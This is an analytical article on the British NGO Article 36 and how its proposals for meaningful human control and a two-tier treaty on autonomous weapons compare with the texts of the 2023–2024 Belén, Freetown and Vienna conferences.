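# Article 36 at the Belén, Freetown and Vienna conferences on autonomous weapons, 2023–2024

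## Article 36 and the debate over autonomous weapons

In 2023 and 2024, governments met in Belén (Costa Rica), Freetown (Sierra Leone) and Vienna to discuss autonomous weapons systems, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without anyone approving the individual strike. By then, UN talks in Geneva had run for about a decade without producing a binding rule. Each meeting ended with a text in favour of a treaty that would ban some of these systems and regulate the rest, a structure diplomats call the two-tier approach.

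Article 36, a small British non-governmental organisation, had argued for that structure before the conferences. It had also introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which many of the diplomats now used routinely. The three texts match its position closely enough that it may have influenced them, but a large coalition of campaigners and many governments wanted much the same thing, so the match alone does not show that it did.

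### The organisation

Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash set up Article 36 after working together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, Nash said they could find no existing group that would let them work on whichever weapon needed attention. The organisation is named after Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, as it explains in its profile on CharityJob, a recruitment site. Governments must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

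Article 36 has stayed small. In 2025 its staff page listed nine people, two of them consultants. Most worked on the bombing and shelling of towns, and only Moyes's entry listed autonomous weapons as a current area of work. The group's stated mission is to reduce harm from weapons, open their development and use to public scrutiny, and work for legal controls.

Moyes, a director, once ran bomb-disposal projects for the charity Mines Advisory Group and later co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. He also sits on an AI ethics panel that advises the British defence ministry. Elizabeth Minor, an advisor at Article 36 until 2025, often argued its case in public. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Minor (2023) told the British Parliament that autonomous weapons systems required additional international law.

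Article 36 was also a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has called for a treaty since 2013, and joined its steering committee. The coalition had grown to more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries by the time of its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Moyes was its coordinator in 2023 and until some point in 2024, and Minor became its head of policy in August 2025. This overlap makes it hard to trace ideas at the conferences to Article 36 in particular, since Moyes led both its tiny office and the worldwide campaign for much of the period.

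Some of the governments involved have also funded Article 36. The organisation's *Who we are* lists funders including the foreign ministries of Austria, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, a British government arms control centre, and the AI company DeepMind. Austria hosted the Vienna conference. The list gives no dates or amounts, and Article 36 states that its work is independent of its funders, so the Austrian funding is evidence of a relationship but does not show who persuaded whom.

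### What counts as an autonomous weapons system

An autonomous weapons system is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One example is a gun that defends a warship against missiles. After the crew switches it on, its radar scans the sky, and a computer compares each radar return with a stored description, such as a small object moving very fast towards the ship. When a return matches, the gun fires. The crew decided beforehand what sort of thing the gun should shoot at, where it would operate and how long it would stay on, but nobody on board chose that particular missile.

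The stored description is the target profile, the set of sensor readings, such as a heat shape or radar signature, that triggers the system to apply force. A profile describes a type of object, so the user cannot know exactly what the system will hit, when, or where. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a commander who cannot identify the target has to judge in advance whether every strike the system might make would be lawful, over the whole area and the whole time it is active. That is manageable for a gun on a ship in open water but may be impossible for a similar system running for a week over a town.

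An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A pressure mine's sensor is its plate, and its target profile is simply a sufficient weight. The definition does not cover autonomy in other functions, so it excludes a missile that steers itself to a target a person has already picked and software that only suggests targets to an officer.

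Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing what people decide from what they leave to a process. In its example, there is no autonomous weapons system when an operator directs an armed drone against a specific target, but there is one when a separate computer and sensor direct the same drone. AI is a separate concern because it can make it harder for users to understand what will set a system off, and it can carry biases from training data into the choice of targets.

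This broad definition includes weapons that armed forces already use with little controversy, such as anti-missile guns. A ban on the entire class would cover these too, which partly explains why Article 36 wants to prohibit some systems and set rules for using the rest.

### "Meaningful human control"

Others had discussed human control over weapons before Article 36 joined the debate. A group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 warned of the loss of human control, and the US Department of Defense used the term in a directive in November 2012. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control.

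Article 36 thought the promise too vague to mean much. A month later it replied with *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper that compared the minister's words with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry imagined a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor before attacking. It then said it would be "only a small technical step" to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, without asking anyone. In the ministry's view, the second drone would be legal too, provided it could properly apply the principles of international humanitarian law (the law of war).

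Both positions could be held together if "control" meant only that somebody had set the limits of the mission. But somebody always does that, even with the most independent weapon anyone has in mind. So Article 36 added an adjective and an object, and asked for *meaningful* human control *over individual attacks*. The 2013 paper gave three minimum requirements:

- The people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects.
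- A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

In Article 36's view, one attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a system went on to make several attacks that each needed a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings. The organisation also raised the legal reviews of new weapons from which it takes its name. Britain carries out these reviews but does not publish the results. Article 36 argued that if human involvement is a condition of passing, the reviewers need a definition of it, and the government had not offered one.

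The phrase spread quickly. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credited Article 36 with coining it. The paper also reported that many states had welcomed the concept at a Geneva meeting in May of that year, while others wanted more work on it. UNIDIR had some connection to Article 36, since Moyes had taken part in a UNIDIR discussion of the subject that same month, but the paper is public and its attribution can be checked.

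UNIDIR noticed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", so some meant control over the weapon and others meant control over certain of its functions. People also disagreed about what "meaningful" required. Some thought a person had to make every decision to attack, while others thought good design and reliable behaviour provided enough control without anyone supervising each decision. UNIDIR did not think this ambiguity made the term unusable, since the law of war already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines.

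The looseness probably helped, because a government could endorse the phrase without choosing between the readings. It also means that delegates who call for meaningful human control, a term they got directly or indirectly from Article 36, may not share the group's view of what that control consists of.

*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), a background paper for another Geneva meeting, returned to the meaning of the term, drawing on Moyes's work with the researcher Heather Roff. In the sense relevant to the later treaty proposals, meaningful human control requires people to understand a system, know where it will operate and limit its use well enough to make real legal and moral judgements about each attack.

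### The CCW and its consensus rule

Those Geneva meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. It consists of a general text and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so one on autonomous weapons systems would have been a natural addition.

According to Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, experts met from 2014 to 2016, and the member states then created a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is a working group of states, open to observers. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that responsibility stays with humans. It could not agree on what should come next. Some states wanted a treaty or protocol (a "legally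 binding instrument" in diplomatic language), some wanted a political declaration, and some wanted only a clearer account of existing law.

The members of the CCW decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion of 2005 defined as the absence of objection, so one government can block a proposal that almost all the others support. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), the vast majority of members at the December 2021 review conference called for a legally binding instrument, while Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed. The conference told the expert group to "consider proposals" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022.

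The rule covers procedure as well as substance. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, and the group spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July the members could not agree whether to meet for ten or twenty days the following year.

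Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots and was arguing for a different forum, so its verdict that the CCW had "run its course" is an advocate's. But the facts about the deadlock do not depend on that verdict. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, likewise reported that consensus had allowed a handful of states, notably Russia and the United States, to hold up binding limits. In November 2026 the CCW's members still needed full consensus for any decision, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) noted.

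Membership was a further difficulty, since only four members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) belonged to the CCW in July 2023, according to CaribMagPlus (2023). UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties in March 2025. The Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia and Suriname were not among them, nor were Gambia, Ghana and Guinea in West Africa. Nigeria signed in 1982 but had still not ratified. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) praised the Belén meeting for bringing in Caribbean states "not represented" in Geneva. That is a little too strong, since states outside the CCW can attend the expert group, though they have no part in its decisions.

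### Meeting elsewhere

By the end of the 2021 review conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico had said they were willing to consider a route outside the CCW. Governments had negotiated three earlier weapons treaties after giving up on forums that worked by consensus. They negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions in independent conferences, and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons through a process that the UN General Assembly began.

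The people at Article 36 knew this method from working on the cluster munitions and nuclear weapons treaties. In 2014, Nash had complained to UNA-UK that states seeking a minimal outcome too often abused the consensus rule, and had wanted the option of a vote when talks stalled. But the organisation stayed in the Geneva talks. In *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations regardless of outcome*, written before the 2021 conference, Article 36 dismissed complaints about CCW procedure as "pointless" and urged states to use the meeting to build a collective voice. Minor (2024) was still addressing the expert group in August 2024, and thanked its chair for a draft text in *No reason to delay negotiations*.

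At the regional conference in Costa Rica, countries from outside the region attended as observers and could not hold up the agenda or veto the final text. Russia, the United States and eleven other countries took part on these terms, according to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by two members of Human Rights Watch. However, the text was not binding on any state, least of all those with the most advanced weapons.

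Luxembourg, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago also hosted meetings on the subject in 2023. At the meeting in Trinidad and Tobago, the Caribbean states issued a declaration through CARICOM (2023). Some accounts give San José as the venue of the Belén conference; Belén lies just outside the city. The three conferences covered here are listed below.

| Place | Date | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Belén, Costa Rica | 23–24 February 2023 | Government of Costa Rica, with the local non-governmental organisation FUNPADEM |
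| Freetown, Sierra Leone | 17–18 April 2024 | Government of Sierra Leone |
| Vienna, Austria | 29–30 April 2024 | Government of Austria |

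## Article 36's case for prohibitions and regulations

In November 2019 Article 36 published *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a three-page note in which Moyes sketched a treaty that would cover a broad range of weapons, prohibit some of them, and place duties on the people who develop and use the rest. Article 36 later turned the sketch into an illustrated leaflet, *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, and restated the rules on 8 May 2024 in its submission to the UN Secretary-General. The outline stayed the same, but Article 36 rewrote one of the two prohibitions, which changed its position on weapons that use machine learning.

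### What the treaty would cover

The treaty would cover any system that applies force on the basis of sensor data when no person first evaluates that data or sets the time and place of the strike. Moyes had explained the idea a few months earlier in a discussion paper, *Target profiles*. An artillery crew fires at a "where and when", a place and time that someone has matched to a target, whereas a sensor weapon applies force to a "what", striking wherever and whenever something of that description appears.

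Some governments wanted a narrower subject. France and Germany said in April 2018 that the Geneva talks concerned only fully autonomous weapons, and that none yet existed. Moyes replied that the narrower definitions proposed all fell within his broad category. He also thought a treaty needed the wider scope to cover weapons that should not be banned but still need limits on their use. In *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), the web page introducing the note, Article 36 pointed out that the broad category would let diplomats start without first agreeing on what "autonomy" or "human control" meant.

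### Two uncertainties, and the duties that follow

A person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly when and where it will strike, or everything that might set it off.

This second uncertainty arises because a target profile usually fits things other than the intended target. A mine that explodes under ten kilograms of pressure will explode under a soldier, a farmer or a cow. Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem. Anti-vehicle mines commonly need about 150 kilograms, but Moyes cites Loughborough University research that found a skipping child can easily exceed that.

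Designers can tighten a profile, but then the weapon starts to miss real targets, such as a tank at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) said in *Article 36 Podcast episode 2* that an army that has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a missile does not want it to drop to the ground because a tank did not match the profile closely enough. Buyers therefore have some reason to prefer a looser profile, even though it produces more false matches.

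The two uncertainties make each other worse. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose, for illustration, that five armoured vehicles and fifteen civilian lorries are in range, all equally likely to trigger it. A single strike then has a one-in-four chance of hitting a military vehicle, but nobody can calculate that chance without knowing how many lorries will drive through in the next six hours.

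Article 36 answers these uncertainties with positive obligations. In the 2024 wording, users must:

- sufficiently understand the system, including what would trigger it to apply force;
- sufficiently evaluate the context in which they would use it;
- sufficiently limit how long and over what area it operates, so that they can apply existing law in a meaningful way.

None of these is much use alone. A commander who knows that lorries match the target profile also needs to know whether there are lorries in the area, and that information goes out of date. Moyes calls a target profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world", and the limits on time and area are meant to keep those assumptions true. Without the limits, a weapon could also roam a region for days and carry out many attacks that someone had judged only once, as a single attack, at the start.

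Article 36 does not propose a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The right limit depends on the weapon and its surroundings, and Moyes thought that numerical caps on the number and scale of strikes would probably be arbitrary. The 2019 note suggested that users should set the number of strikes in an attack. The 2024 list leaves this out, but Article 36 supported such a limit three months later in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), a commentary on a draft from the Geneva expert group.

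### The two prohibitions

One prohibition covers systems that target people, meaning those whose target profiles are intended to represent human beings. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) explains that this ban does not cover a weapon that attacks tanks, even though it may well kill the crew, because its target profile describes a vehicle. The coalition would apply the ban even to systems under meaningful human control. According to the leaflet, the ban applies whether or not the weapon is designed to kill.

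The other prohibition covers systems that people cannot control. In 2019 Moyes proposed banning systems "so complex in their functioning that they cannot be meaningfully controlled". His two likely examples were a system whose profile comes from machine learning, so that commanders do not know which characteristics trigger it, and a system whose profile changes after activation without a commander's approval. The leaflet added systems that "set their own goals". In its 2024 submission, Article 36 dropped complexity as the test and proposed banning any system that people cannot use in line with the positive obligations. Austria has used similar wording.

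The newer test gives different results for very simple and very complex systems. A very simple buried device that stays live for years and can't be switched off would fail, because its users understand it but cannot limit how long it operates. A highly complex system could pass if its users knew what would set it off and could confine it. These results are inferences from the wording, and they seem to be improvements, because complexity was only a stand-in for loss of control.

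The drawback is that the ban now has no content separate from the duty, so if states read "sufficiently understand" loosely, they weaken both. Article 36 also expects much of the assessment to happen in national weapons reviews, but Moyes had warned in *Target profiles* that such reviews could not build a shared standard without clearer international rules.

### Four cases

Article 36 has said what should happen in most of the cases below. The rest has to come from applying its rules.

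| Case | Outcome | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile gun | Allowed, with duties on its users | Stated |
| Drone that a person directs at a specific target | Not an autonomous weapons system | Stated |
| The same drone, directed by an outside computer and sensor | Within the treaty; banned or regulated according to its target profile and how well users can control it | Scope stated, the rest inferred |
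| Tank profile built by machine learning | Banned in the leaflet; assessed case by case in 2024 | Stated |
| Sensor weapon aimed at people | Banned | Stated |

The leaflet uses Phalanx, a radar-guided anti-missile gun that entered service in 1980, as an example. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Some states prefer to talk about "lethal" autonomous weapons systems partly because they feared that a treaty might prohibit systems of this kind.

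Article 36 answers that neither prohibition applies, because users of such guns can know what will trigger them and control where and for how long they run, and because the guns fire at weapons. It adds that the duties match what armed forces already do. The evidence mostly supports this. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects, mostly in places without civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time. However, missile defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft that matched their target profiles, as Minor acknowledged in the podcast. A crew that left such a gun running unattended beside a busy air route would presumably breach Article 36's proposed rules, though the gun itself would remain legal.

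This should reassure a government that only wants to keep its missile defences, but less so if it does not want a treaty to regulate how it operates them. The proposal also gives no legal weight to whether a weapon is defensive. It would ban a border gun that shoots people automatically, even though that gun is defensive too.

Article 36 uses the example of a drone to show that the rules should apply to a process, not an object. It does not say whether the version directed by an outside computer would be lawful. If the computer searched for radar transmitters over a small area for twenty minutes, the positive obligations would probably be enough. If it searched for people, the treaty would ban the drone.

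Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025) defends the same point by objecting to the Geneva draft's phrase "an integrated combination", which could suggest that all the parts have to be in one physical unit. That reading would let a state escape the rules by putting the sensor on a different aircraft. One drawback of focusing on process is that an inspector can count drones but cannot see from the outside how somebody last configured them.

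Engineers might train a system on thousands of images until it recognises tanks almost every time. In the podcast, Moyes worried that the user would still know very little about what else the system would take for a tank. The system has learned some pattern in the data, and it may be that nobody knows which one. Testing it on tanks shows how often it misses one, but to find all the false matches, testers would have to show it everything that is not a tank, which is far too much to test. It may even mistake an object for a tank when a person would see no resemblance.

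The leaflet treats such "black box" profiles as prohibited. It contrasts them with Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that searches an area for particular signatures. The treaty would allow Brimstone, subject to the positive obligations. By 2024 Article 36 no longer said whether learned profiles should be prohibited. Reviewers would have to consider the agreed rule, how the particular machine-learning function works, and what its outputs mean for the system as a whole. This is more defensible than banning a technique, since some learned profiles may turn out to be easier to understand than others, but it leaves open the case most people now worry about.

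The leaflet's example of a weapon aimed at people is the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, in automatic mode. Specifying the mode implies that this ban would not cover the same gun if a person decided on each shot.

### How much understanding is "sufficient"?

In its August 2024 comments, Article 36 asks for a "sufficient functional understanding" of the system, which means that users know what will trigger it in the place where they intend to deploy it, not that they can read its code. Training and testing contribute to this understanding, and the testing has to relate to concrete circumstances. *Target profiles* gives an example of failure. If engineers test an engine-heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that it targets armoured vehicles, the commander does not understand the weapon, because nobody has checked how it responds to a bus.

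A user who cannot name the civilian objects that match the profile has not met the standard. But Article 36 does not say what rate of unexplained false matches would be too high, or whether good test statistics can make up for not knowing why a system reacts as it does. Two governments could therefore review the same learned profile in good faith and disagree about whether its user meets the standard.

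Open standards are common in the law of war. Commanders must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, for example, but have to work out what that involves. Article 36 wants states to agree the rule first and then share practice on particular technologies. That seems reasonable for a treaty that has to outlast current software, but existing standards have decades of military practice behind them, and this one would start with almost none. Article 36 listed the lack of a clear duty to understand the system as one of the two main shortcomings of the Geneva draft of November 2024.

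Another problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the threshold. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object the weapon attacks, so a user cannot complete it when activating the weapon, which is when the ICRC would require it. If Sari is right, a user could understand a target profile perfectly and still not have verified the particular lorry that matches it an hour later. This matters little for an incoming missile, which is a military target in any circumstances, but a good deal for a lorry and even more for a person.

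### Should a treaty ban systems that target people?

Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) argues that if an enemy may legally kill a combatant at any time in war, it is unclear what right a machine would violate by doing so.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and argues that, as sensors and AI improve, machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than people do. In his view, critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his anger, but no such soldier exists, because real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. If machines do come to comply better, a permanent ban would cause more deaths, including among civilians.

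Article 36's legal reply concerns soldiers whom it is illegal to attack because they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, having surrendered or been wounded or knocked unconscious. A soldier can become protected within seconds, so this can happen after someone has activated the weapon but before it fires. The rule is also hard to encode. According to the ICRC, there is no agreed way to surrender, and states differ on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Fencing civilians out of the area does not protect the wounded soldiers inside it.

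This refutes the simple claim that soldiers are always legitimate targets, but not Heller, who could say that frightened soldiers also misread surrenders and that a future machine might do so less often.

Maya Brehm answers that kind of argument in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). She calls such promised machines "imaginary techno-fixes" and argues that deciding whether someone is taking part in hostilities requires a judgement about circumstances that calculations on sensor data cannot replace. She is also wary of simplifying the problem by clearing an area of civilians. Once an army has declared a danger zone, anyone still in it may have to show that they are not a target, even though the law puts the burden on the attacker.

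The 2021 note from Stop Killer Robots presents this as a dilemma. A system that targets people either attacks everyone in the area, in which case its user has to rely on civilians staying away, or picks out certain people by features that a sensor can detect, which introduces bias. Moyes points to reports that US officials counted "military-age" men killed by drone strikes as combatants, and asks what would stop somebody from building the same assumption into a target profile. Article 36 does not think checking the training data for bias would be enough, and regards a complete ban as the only adequate response.

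*Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (Dawes 2022), a paper for Article 36, disputes the claim that machines would commit fewer atrocities because they feel no hatred or panic. Dawes argues that atrocities come mostly from institutions and what they teach people about the enemy, and that the same institutions will build and program the machines. The machines will also let an army that wants to kill civilians do so on a larger scale. This is a good reason to doubt that removing emotion removes the danger, but it does not show that machines would do worse than soldiers in an army that tries to obey the law, which is the comparison Heller cares about. Neither side has field data to settle that question.

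Article 36's argument from dignity, which does not depend on such data, is that killing somebody because they match a pattern of sensor readings is dehumanising, however accurate the match. Heller objects that a weapon does not "decide" anything, since people chose beforehand what it should attack. This is a fair criticism of slogans about machines deciding who lives and who dies, but it has less force against Moyes, who agrees that people are responsible and objects to how the process represents its victims.

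Philosophers have not agreed on why this is worse than a shell that kills people its crew never saw. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, complains that the debate still lacks a clear definition of dignity. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, opposes these weapons but concedes that the strongest version of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. Otherwise, what respect for an enemy requires is largely a matter of convention. This weakens dignity as a proof that such weapons are wrong in themselves, but it is less of a problem for a campaign that wants a treaty, because states can establish such conventions by treaty. Brehm notes that states have already banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers, under rules based on what a weapon does to people.

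Article 36's preferred precedent is the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines and left anti-vehicle mines legal. In practice, the two types differ mainly in their target profile, since anti-personnel mines need much less weight to set them off. States have therefore already drawn a line between sensor weapons for people and sensor weapons for vehicles. They have also had to police that line, in disputes over anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person could trigger them. Similar disputes would surely follow over a target profile for motorcycles, for example.

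The comparison with landmines is weaker as a reason for acting. Campaigners against landmines could point to harm already done, whereas Stop Killer Robots said in 2021 that weapons which target people by sensor, without a human decision, were not in extensive use. The coalition saw this as an argument for a ban, because most armed forces would have little to give up. It also means that Article 36 is asking governments to renounce these weapons before knowing how well they would work. The grounds for doing so are a moral objection and a legal risk that Article 36's opponents expect technology to reduce.

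## What the Belén, Freetown and Vienna conferences agreed

All three conferences ended with support for a two-tier treaty, but the governments did not agree on which systems to prohibit. The conferences' final texts also differ in standing. At Belén and Freetown, government delegations adopted communiqués, joint political statements with no legal force. At Vienna, Austria wrote a chair's summary on its own authority and invited other states to associate themselves with it. Only 20 states, including Austria, had done so when the UN collected governments' views a few weeks later.

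### Belén

Shortly before the Belén conference, Stop Killer Robots held a meeting in Costa Rica for 68 campaigners from 29 countries. According to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told the meeting's closing session that his government, which hosted the Belén conference, wanted a binding treaty and could not wait any longer.

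Sources differ on how many states backed the communiqué. Article 36 gives 33, as does The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023). The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) gives 32, and the Just Security article gives "over 30". The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report that collects governments' views, reproduces the whole communiqué, which has no list of signatories.

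Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) also gives 33, but names only 29 countries from the region as participants, leaving out Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 states in total, so the figure may count the whole region. Either the list of participants is incomplete or some governments endorsed the text without attending. "More than 30" is about as precise a figure as can safely be given.

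Article 36's part at Belén seems to have been small. In a comment Moyes published on 3 March 2023, the organisation welcomed the communiqué as a model for other regions. Neither that comment nor the Just Security article mentions a speech by anyone from Article 36. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch put the campaign's case to the delegates. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she concentrated on systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful human control. Article 36 wants to prohibit the same two categories, so the delegates heard the substance of its position from another member of the coalition.

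In the communiqué, the delegates called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" and recognised the need for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations to guarantee that control. They also acknowledged the need to:

- promote urgent negotiations on such an instrument;
- take an active part in developing common positions;
- work more closely with international organisations, civil society and academics;
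- keep discussing recommendations that they could promote in the CCW and elsewhere.

Moyes wrote that this "commits states to a clear common goal". The delegates' wording is a little milder, since they acknowledged a need for further action. They did not say which systems a treaty should ban, what it should require of users, or when and where governments should negotiate it. Moyes also noted that they had set no specific roadmap.

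UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) took the word "prohibitions" to suggest that the states wanted to ban systems that target humans, among others. Some of them did. The Caribbean states' declaration of September 2023 calls for a ban on systems used against people, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. But the Belén communiqué does not commit the whole region to such a ban. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, Costa Rica proposes a ban on systems that lack meaningful human control. It objects to reducing human beings to data points but does not ask for a separate ban on targeting them.

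The call for a treaty spread beyond the region a month after Belén, when the leaders of the 22 Ibero-American countries, which include Spain, Portugal and Andorra, issued a statement that repeated much of the communiqué.

### Freetown

Article 36 had a more visible role in Freetown, where Sierra Leone hosted a conference for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in April 2024. President Julius Maada Bio opened it with a call for an international legal instrument. According to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*, Moyes then spoke on an expert panel about the risks to international peace and security, and about prohibitions and regulations that could strengthen the existing rules. Delegates at the conference endorsed this two-tier approach.

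ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) contains four commitments. The representatives of the member states promised to:

- support urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument "with specific prohibitions and regulations", in line with international law and ethical principles;
- strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that would help to bring about such an instrument;
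- work with international organisations, civil society and academics on the problems these weapons raise;
- work together towards a common regional position along the lines of the communiqué.

Despite the word "specific", they did not specify any prohibition or regulation. They came closest in the preamble, where they noted, but did not adopt, the UN Secretary-General's call to ban systems that function without human control and cannot comply with the law of war, and to regulate all others. They left out his deadline of 2026.

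In other respects the Freetown text is firmer than the one from Belén, because the delegates wrote "commit" where the Latin American and Caribbean delegates had acknowledged a need. The Freetown delegates also raised a regional concern of their own, that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and would reach traffickers, terrorists and other armed groups in a region that already suffers from badly regulated arms. Article 36's treaty proposal is mainly about control and dignity, so this concern more likely reflects West African experience than anything Moyes told the delegates.

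The delegates used some of the campaign's language, warning of "digital dehumanization", the central theme of the Stop Killer Robots meeting in Costa Rica the year before. Campaigners use the term to mean reducing people to data points and then making decisions or taking actions that harm them. The delegates also cited the Belén communiqué, much as Moyes had hoped other regions would.

### Vienna

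The Vienna conference was far larger, with more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. Austria (2024) described it as the largest global gathering on the subject so far. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) counts 60 of the coalition's campaigners among the participants. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all made statements, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). With those governments taking part, a negotiated text would have been much harder to reach than at a regional meeting.

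Moyes sat on the panel on human control and accountability under the law. The other speakers included the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Dröge, and the Yale law professor Harold Hongju Koh. Diplomats from Sierra Leone and Austria moderated. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* reports that he argued for the positive obligations and for a ban on systems that people cannot use in line with them. At a side event, he repeated that national weapons reviews were important but would not be enough by themselves.

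On 30 April Elizabeth Minor spoke for Article 36 in the session for statements. In *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Minor (2024) said that governments already broadly agreed on what an autonomous weapons system is and on a structure of prohibitions and positive obligations. She wanted willing states to start negotiations in a forum where "a highly militarised minority" could not block them. Otherwise, she said, the countries using these weapons would set the norms through practice.

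Minor ended by asking states that had raised general ethical concerns, or concerns about bias, to recognise that targeting people is the most fundamental ethical problem and to support a specific ban. They had probably not yet agreed to this, since she was still asking.

In the chair's summary, Austria reported "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which a treaty would prohibit systems that people cannot use in accordance with international law or that are "ethically unacceptable", and regulate all others. Austria also listed points from the panels that it considered central to any future rules. It stated that all this was without prejudice to the positions of the states present. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, likewise reported strong support for regulation but no conclusion on how to regulate.

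One of Austria's points was that "targeting people is a most pressing ethical issue". Article 36 quoted this as "the most pressing ethical issue". The misquotation may well be a slip, but it turns one serious concern among several into the main one, which is Article 36's view and not necessarily Austria's.

The UN report, which contains views received by 25 May 2024, lists the 20 states that had associated themselves with the summary "thus far", about one in seven of those that attended. Costa Rica was on the list, but Sierra Leone and the other ECOWAS countries were not, although they had called for a treaty in Freetown two weeks before the conference. The low number does not show that the other states opposed a treaty, because they had less than four weeks to respond, but it makes the summary poor evidence of what 144 governments think.

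### Comparison with Article 36's proposal

| Article 36's position | Belén | Freetown | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningful human control | "Paramount" | "Critical" | Human control "must prevail" |
| Ban on systems that target people | No | No | No, but an ethical concern |
| Duties on users | None listed | None listed | No formal list; users need to understand the system, its context and the likely outcome |
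| Negotiations where no state has a veto | Mentions the CCW and "other multilateral forums" | No forum named | No forum named |
| Treaty by 2026 | No date | No date | Reports the call for 2026 and says many states support it |

The Vienna text comes closest to Article 36's position on the duties of users. In one of the points from the panels, Austria wrote that systems people cannot adequately understand, or limit to a specific context, "cannot be subject to human control" and so would be incompatible with lawful use. This is almost exactly Article 36's test for banning uncontrollable systems. But Austria left this point out of the passage on convergence among states, where the legal test is only whether people can use a system lawfully. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept that test and reject Article 36's.

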